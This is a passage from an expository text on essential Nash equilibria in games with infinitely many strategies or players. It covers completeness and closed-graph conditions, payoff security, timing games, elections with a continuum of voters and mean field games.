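Govindan and Wilson call checking stability directly "a forbidding task", because it requires working out the graph of equilibria over all small trembles and the topology of its projection. For applications, they suggest narrowing the candidates with iterated dominance and forward induction, considering only connected sets of undominated equilibria, and then trying perturbations suited to the problem.

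## Essential equilibria with infinitely many strategies or players

A seller who sets a price, or a duellist who decides when to fire, chooses from a continuum of strategies. Each payoff is then a function instead of a finite list of numbers, and many functions have no largest value. A game close to one with an equilibrium may therefore have no equilibrium.

Suppose a single player chooses $x$ between 0 and 1 and receives $-x$, so the best choice is 0. As we saw earlier, this equilibrium is essential if errors leave the payoff function continuous. Now lower the payoff at $x = 0$ alone, from 0 to $-\delta$. The player now wants to choose the smallest number above 0, but there is no such number. This game therefore has no equilibrium, although it is also within $\delta$ of the original.

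So the same equilibrium is essential among continuous payoff functions but not among all bounded ones. Carbonell-Nicolau therefore defines an equilibrium of an infinite game as essential relative to a class of games if every game in the class that is close enough to the original game has an equilibrium near the original equilibrium. An equilibrium that is essential relative to one class is also essential relative to any smaller class that contains the original game.

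### Three conditions on the class

To prove that most games in a class have only essential equilibria, Carbonell-Nicolau uses three conditions:

- The class is complete. If the games in a sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, the sequence converges to a game in the class.
- Every game in the class has an equilibrium.
- The equilibrium correspondence has a closed graph, so limits of equilibria are equilibria.

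If the strategy sets are also compact, Fort's argument works as it did for finite games, and the essential games are dense in the class.

Continuous payoffs don't guarantee the second condition for pure strategies. Let two players choose $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. Player 1 receives $-(x-y)^2$ and Player 2 always receives 0, so the pure equilibria are the profiles with $x = y$. If Player 2 instead receives $\delta(x-y)^2$ for some small $\delta > 0$, Player 1 wants to match and Player 2 wants to differ. No pure equilibrium is left, so even the set of all pure equilibria of the original game is not essential. Fort's argument still produces a dense set of essential games, but a game without equilibria counts as essential because it has no equilibrium to fail the test.

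The usual remedy is to require quasiconcave payoffs, meaning that for any payoff level, the strategies that give a player at least that much form a convex set. Player 2's payoff $\delta(x-y)^2$ violates this requirement because strategies on either side of $x$ are better than $x$ itself.

*Further results on essential Nash equilibria in normal-form games* (Carbonell-Nicolau, 2015) gives an example in which the third condition fails. A single player chooses $x$ from 0 to 1 and receives 0 at $x = 0$, $1-x$ for $0 < x < 1$, and 1 at $x = 1$. The only best choice is 1, since payoffs near 0 approach 1 without reaching it. A nearby game caps the payoffs for $0 < x < 1$ at $1-\delta$ and lowers the payoff at $x = 1$ to $1-2\delta$, where $\delta$ is small. Its best choices are the numbers above 0 and up to $\delta$. As $\delta$ shrinks, they converge to 0, where the payoff in the original game is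 0. The original equilibrium is therefore unique but not essential. If the closed graph and existence conditions had both held, uniqueness would have made it essential.

If the space of games is not complete, Fort's argument still gives a residual set of essential games, but that set need not be dense. In the rational numbers, for example, each point is nowhere dense and there are countably many points, so the empty set is residual.

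### Uncertain strategy sets and constraints

Jian Yu's 1999 paper *Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games* extended Wu and Jiang's theorem to infinite games. In Yu's first model, only the payoffs vary. In the second, the strategy sets vary too, as they would if an analyst were unsure of a factory's capacity. In the third, the payoffs vary together with the feasibility constraints, which determine what each player can do given the others' choices, as when fishing boats share a quota. In all three models, most games in Baire's sense are essential or satisfy a weaker version of the property.

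For the first model, Carbonell-Nicolau reports conditions that allow some discontinuous payoffs. Strategy sets must be compact and convex, and each payoff must be concave in the player's own strategy. Each payoff must also be lower semicontinuous in the other players' strategies, so its value at a point never exceeds the values it approaches nearby. The sum of all payoffs must be upper semicontinuous, so its value at a point is never below the values it approaches nearby.

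When strategy sets vary, discontinuous payoffs can prevent the graph of the equilibrium correspondence from being closed. *Essential equilibrium in normal-form games with perturbed actions and payoffs* (Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl, 2018) gives an example with one player, who receives 1 for choosing $x = 1$ and 0 for any other number in $[0, 1]$. Suppose the interval shrinks to $[0, 1-\delta]$ while the payoff function stays the same. Yu's distance between the two games is small when $\delta$ is small, because the intervals almost coincide. But the player has lost the only strategy with a positive payoff, so every remaining strategy is an equilibrium. In particular, 0 is an equilibrium of the new game for every $\delta > 0$ but not of the original game, so the graph is not closed.

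Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl measure the distance between two games by matching their strategies one-to-one in a way that preserves convexity. The games are close if some such matching moves every strategy only slightly and changes payoffs only slightly. Under this measure, the shortened game is close to the original only if its own endpoint, $1-\delta$, has a payoff of about 1.

With this solution, their space of games is no longer complete. For example, games with one continuous payoff function and the strategy sets $[0, 1/n]$ get closer and closer to one another, but the intervals shrink to a single point, and there is no one-to-one matching between an interval and a point. Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl therefore prove that the essential games are residual, but they obtain density only within complete subclasses.

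### Discontinuous payoffs

When two sellers compete for one buyer, a tiny price cut can win the whole sale, so each seller's profit is discontinuous in prices. Carbonell-Nicolau (2010) shows that Yu's theorem for payoff perturbations holds under weaker conditions. Each player's payoff need only be quasiconcave in that player's own strategy, and generalized payoff security replaces lower semicontinuity.

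Philip Reny introduced the basic version of payoff security. It requires that, at any strategy profile, each player has a strategy that earns almost their current payoff even if the other players change their strategies slightly. A seller who ties with a rival can achieve this by charging slightly less. The generalized version lets the player's response vary with the others' changes, within limits. The sum of payoffs must still be upper semicontinuous, but this allows one seller's payoff to drop suddenly if the other's rises by as much.

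Under these conditions, the equilibrium correspondence has a closed graph. Suppose a sequence of games converges to $u$, their equilibria $x^n$ converge to a profile $x$, and the players' payoffs at $x^n$ converge to numbers $\alpha_i$. If $x$ is not an equilibrium of $u$, some player $i$ can gain by deviating from it.

If $u_i(x) \ge \alpha_i$, the deviation earns more than $\alpha_i$. By payoff security, player $i$ can then secure more than $\alpha_i$ when the others play as in $x^n$, for large $n$, contradicting that $x^n$ is an equilibrium. If $u_i(x) < \alpha_i$, player $i$'s payoff drops in the limit. The sum of payoffs cannot drop, so some other player $j$ has $u_j(x) > \alpha_j$. Player $j$ can then secure more than $\alpha_j$ near $x$, which leads to the same contradiction.

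The class is also complete, because uniform limits preserve its conditions. Reny's weaker condition, better-reply security, is enough for existence and a closed graph but can fail in the limit. In Carbonell-Nicolau's example, two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. If both choose 0, Player 1 gets 0 and Player 2 gets 1. Otherwise Player 1 gets 1 and Player 2 gets 0. The equilibria are the profiles in which Player 1 chooses a positive number, so they can converge to a profile with $x_1 = 0$, which is not an equilibrium. The game is therefore not better-reply secure. Adding $x_1/n$ to Player 1's payoff makes the game better-reply secure, since Player 1 can then secure $1 + 1/n$ by choosing 1. As $n$ grows, these modified games converge uniformly to the original game.

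In the complete class, a dense set of games have only essential pure equilibria. A corollary covers mixed equilibria under a stronger condition, uniform payoff security, which requires each strategy to have a single substitute that works against everything the other players might do.

### A race to act first

Carbonell-Nicolau's 2015 paper widens the class again and applies the result to a timing game. Two players each choose a time between 0 and 1 at which to act. A player who acts first, at time $t$, gets $a(t)$, and the other gets $c(t)$. If both act at $t$, each gets $b(t)$. The payoffs satisfy $a(t) > b(t) > c(t)$ at every time $t$, and the three functions satisfy mild continuity conditions. Economists have used similar games to study duels, research and development, and patent races.

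In the only pure equilibrium, both players act at time 0. If they planned to act together later, either would gain by acting just before the other. If one planned to act first, the other would do better by acting at the same time. The 2010 theorem does not cover every such game, because payoffs can fail to be quasiconcave, for example when $a(t)$ falls and then rises.

The discontinuity makes this equilibrium unusually robust. Let $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$ at all times. Acting at time 0 earns each player 1, and waiting any length of time earns 0. If payoffs change by less than 1/2, waiting is still worse, so the same profile remains an equilibrium. It is therefore persistent even though we measure distance by payoffs alone. No equilibrium is persistent under that distance when payoffs are continuously differentiable, which is why Lotidis and colleagues compared gradients instead.

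The wider class consists of games with a positive margin $\varepsilon$ and all limits of such games. Roughly, a game has margin $\varepsilon$ if, near any profile that is not an equilibrium, each player can secure some payoff level plus $\varepsilon$, while at each nearby profile at least one player gets less than their own level. Some of the limits have no equilibrium, such as the game in which a single player chooses $x$ and receives $x$ if $x$ is below 1 and 0 if $x = 1$. The second of the three conditions therefore fails for the whole class. But the games with a positive margin form an open and dense part of it, and Carbonell-Nicolau applies Fort's argument to them separately for each margin.

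### Trembles can lead out of the class

In a finite game, every essential equilibrium is strictly perfect, because trembles amount to a small change in the payoff table. Carbonell-Nicolau (2014) points out a gap in this argument for infinite games. We can still rewrite trembles as payoff changes, but the equilibrium is essential relative to a particular class of games, and the rewritten game may lie outside that class.

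In one of the paper's examples, two players choose numbers between 0 and 1. Player 1's payoff is 1 if Player 1 chooses 1 or if both players choose 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Player 2's payoff is always 0. The relevant class of games requires each of a player's strategies to have a safe substitute that earns almost as much even if the other player changes strategy slightly. For almost all strategies, under some distribution of trembles, the substitute must also not be noticeably better than the original. The example meets both requirements, because 1/2 is the only strategy of Player 1 that needs replacing.

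Now suppose Player 1's trembles land on 1/2 with positive probability. Then, whatever Player 1 intends, the payoff is slightly higher when Player 2 intends exactly 1/2. The only safe substitute is 1, which is much better than almost every strategy it would replace, so the perturbed game is no longer in the class.

This shows only that the finite proof does not carry over. The game's essential equilibria may all still be strictly perfect. Carbonell-Nicolau proves that in most games of the class just described, which contains the perturbed games for some trembles, every mixed equilibrium is both essential and perfect. In most games of a smaller class, which requires suitable substitutes for all strategies and not just almost all, every equilibrium is essential and strictly perfect. Both results use the largest payoff difference as the distance between games, and Carbonell-Nicolau leaves open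 whether they hold for other natural distances.

### An election with a continuum of voters

In *Essential equilibria of large games*, Correa and Torres-Martínez (2013) study games with a continuum of small players and finitely many large ones. A small player affects the others only through aggregates such as vote shares.

The set of equilibrium profiles need not be compact in such a game. For example, if voters care only about the result and no single vote affects it, every pattern of votes is an equilibrium. Patterns that alternate faster and faster between two parties have no limiting pattern, although each party always has half the votes. Correa and Torres-Martínez therefore compare only the aggregates and the large players' strategies. With that change, most continuous games are essential, and so is a game with a unique equilibrium aggregate and unique strategies for the large players.

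They also allow the analyst to choose a family of perturbations, described by parameters that form a complete space. The same results hold for this family, with one exception. The 2013 paper states that minimal essential sets are connected if the parameters form a convex set, such as a plane. This fails for a large player who faces the earlier tie between A and B. The possible pairs of payoffs form a plane, but the minimal essential set consists of the two pure choices, so it is not connected.

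Their main application is an election in which each voter supports a party or abstains, and each party's chance of winning equals its share of the votes cast. Voter $t$ values party $p$ at $v_t(p)$ and has one favourite. Voting for $p$ also brings a private satisfaction of

$$\mu\,\bigl(v_t(p) - \eta_t\bigr),$$

where $\eta_t$ is higher for people less interested in politics. A voter is politically engaged if $\eta_t$ is below the value of the favourite party.

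When $\mu = 0$, nobody has a reason to vote one way or another, so there is a continuum of equilibria. For any $\mu > 0$, engaged voters support their favourite party and everyone else abstains. Suppose 24% of people are engaged supporters of party A, 16% are engaged supporters of party B, and nobody else is engaged. Then A wins with probability 0.6, however small $\mu$ is. If only $\mu$ can vary, this voting pattern is the only essential equilibrium of the game with $\mu = 0$. Correa and Torres-Martínez offer this result as an explanation of why engaged people vote, and the published version, *Essential equilibria of large generalized games* (2014), keeps this application.

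The conclusion depends heavily on which perturbations are allowed. If $\mu$ stays at 0 and every voter gets a tiny bonus for abstaining, nobody votes in any equilibrium of the new game, so the parties' shares of the population are 0 and 0 instead of 0.24 and 0.16. The equilibrium with engaged voters is essential in the one-parameter family but not in the class of all continuous payoffs. No equilibrium of the election is essential in that larger class, because a tiny bonus for voting A would instead make everyone vote A.

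Correa and Torres-Martínez note that their result also holds for other changes to voters' payoffs, provided that voters keep the same preferences over alternatives. The result depends mainly on this condition, because voters are indifferent at $\mu = 0$ and the chosen perturbations break every tie in favour of the behaviour that the model is meant to explain.

### Mean field games

In a mean field game, a continuum of players move between states over time, and each responds to the distribution of the whole population. Neumann considers games with finitely many states and actions. A player's action and the population distribution determine the player's reward and the rate at which the player moves between states. A stationary equilibrium is a distribution $m$ and a strategy $\pi$ such that $\pi$ is optimal when the population stays at $m$, and the population stays at $m$ when everyone uses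 $\pi$.

The distance between two games is the largest difference in transition rates plus the largest difference in rewards. Neumann verifies the three conditions for this distance, so the essential games are dense.

Neumann also gives a test for individual equilibria that works even when a game has several. An equilibrium is essential if

1. everyone uses a deterministic strategy $d$, which is the only optimal strategy at the distribution $m$, and
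2. $m$ is an essential stationary point under $d$, meaning that any small change in the transition rates leaves a stationary distribution near $m$.

The first condition gives $d$ a positive advantage over every other deterministic strategy. Small changes in the rates, the rewards or the distribution change expected rewards only slightly, so $d$ remains the only optimal strategy. By the second condition, the new game has a stationary distribution near $m$, and this distribution and $d$ together form an equilibrium of that game.

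The second condition holds if $m$ is the only stationary distribution under $d$. It can fail, for example, if the net flow between two states touches zero at $m$ without changing sign, since a slight extra flow then removes the stationary point. In a model of consumer choice, Neumann's test shows that all deterministic equilibria are essential except at a few exact parameter values. The test does not cover mixed strategies. After a perturbation, players may have to mix differently to remain indifferent, and the stationary distributions under different mixtures need not be close.

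### Other classes and other distances

A narrower class of games can give stronger conclusions. *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria in 'Almost All' Zero-Sum Continuous Games* (2020) considers two-player zero-sum games in which one smooth function $f$ determines both payoffs. At a differential Nash equilibrium, each player's payoff has zero slope and curves strictly downwards in that player's own strategy. If we add a small enough multiple of any fixed smooth function to $f$, exactly one differential Nash equilibrium remains near the original.

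The proof uses the implicit function theorem, which requires a nonsingular Jacobian, and the zero-sum restriction guarantees one. If both players instead receive $-(x-y)^2$, every interior profile with $x = y$ is an equilibrium that satisfies the same slope and curvature conditions. But adding a bonus of $\delta x$ to Player 1's payoff removes all of these equilibria, because Player 1 then wants to be $\delta/2$ above Player 2, who still wants to match.

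Allowing a wider class of games can leave fewer essential sets, as redundant strategies did in the tie between A and B. If we allow all continuous quasiconcave payoffs in that example, adding $-\eta(p-q)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of A, makes any chosen $q$ the only equilibrium, so only the whole interval is essential.

The distance matters as well as the class. In *Some further results on the stability of Ky Fan's points*, Xiang, He and colleagues (2017) compare two ways of measuring a perturbation in a general problem that includes Nash equilibrium. The first uses the largest difference in values, like the payoff distance. The second measures, for each alternative $x$, how far the perturbation moves the set of choices that $x$ does not improve on.

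For a single player with a constant payoff on the interval from 0 to 1, each of these sets is the whole interval. Adding $\delta x$ to the payoff is a tiny change under the payoff distance but a large one under the second distance, because $x = 1$ now improves on every choice except itself. None of this player's equilibria is essential under the payoff distance, but all of them are under the second, since any one-player game close to this one must have best choices near every point of the interval.
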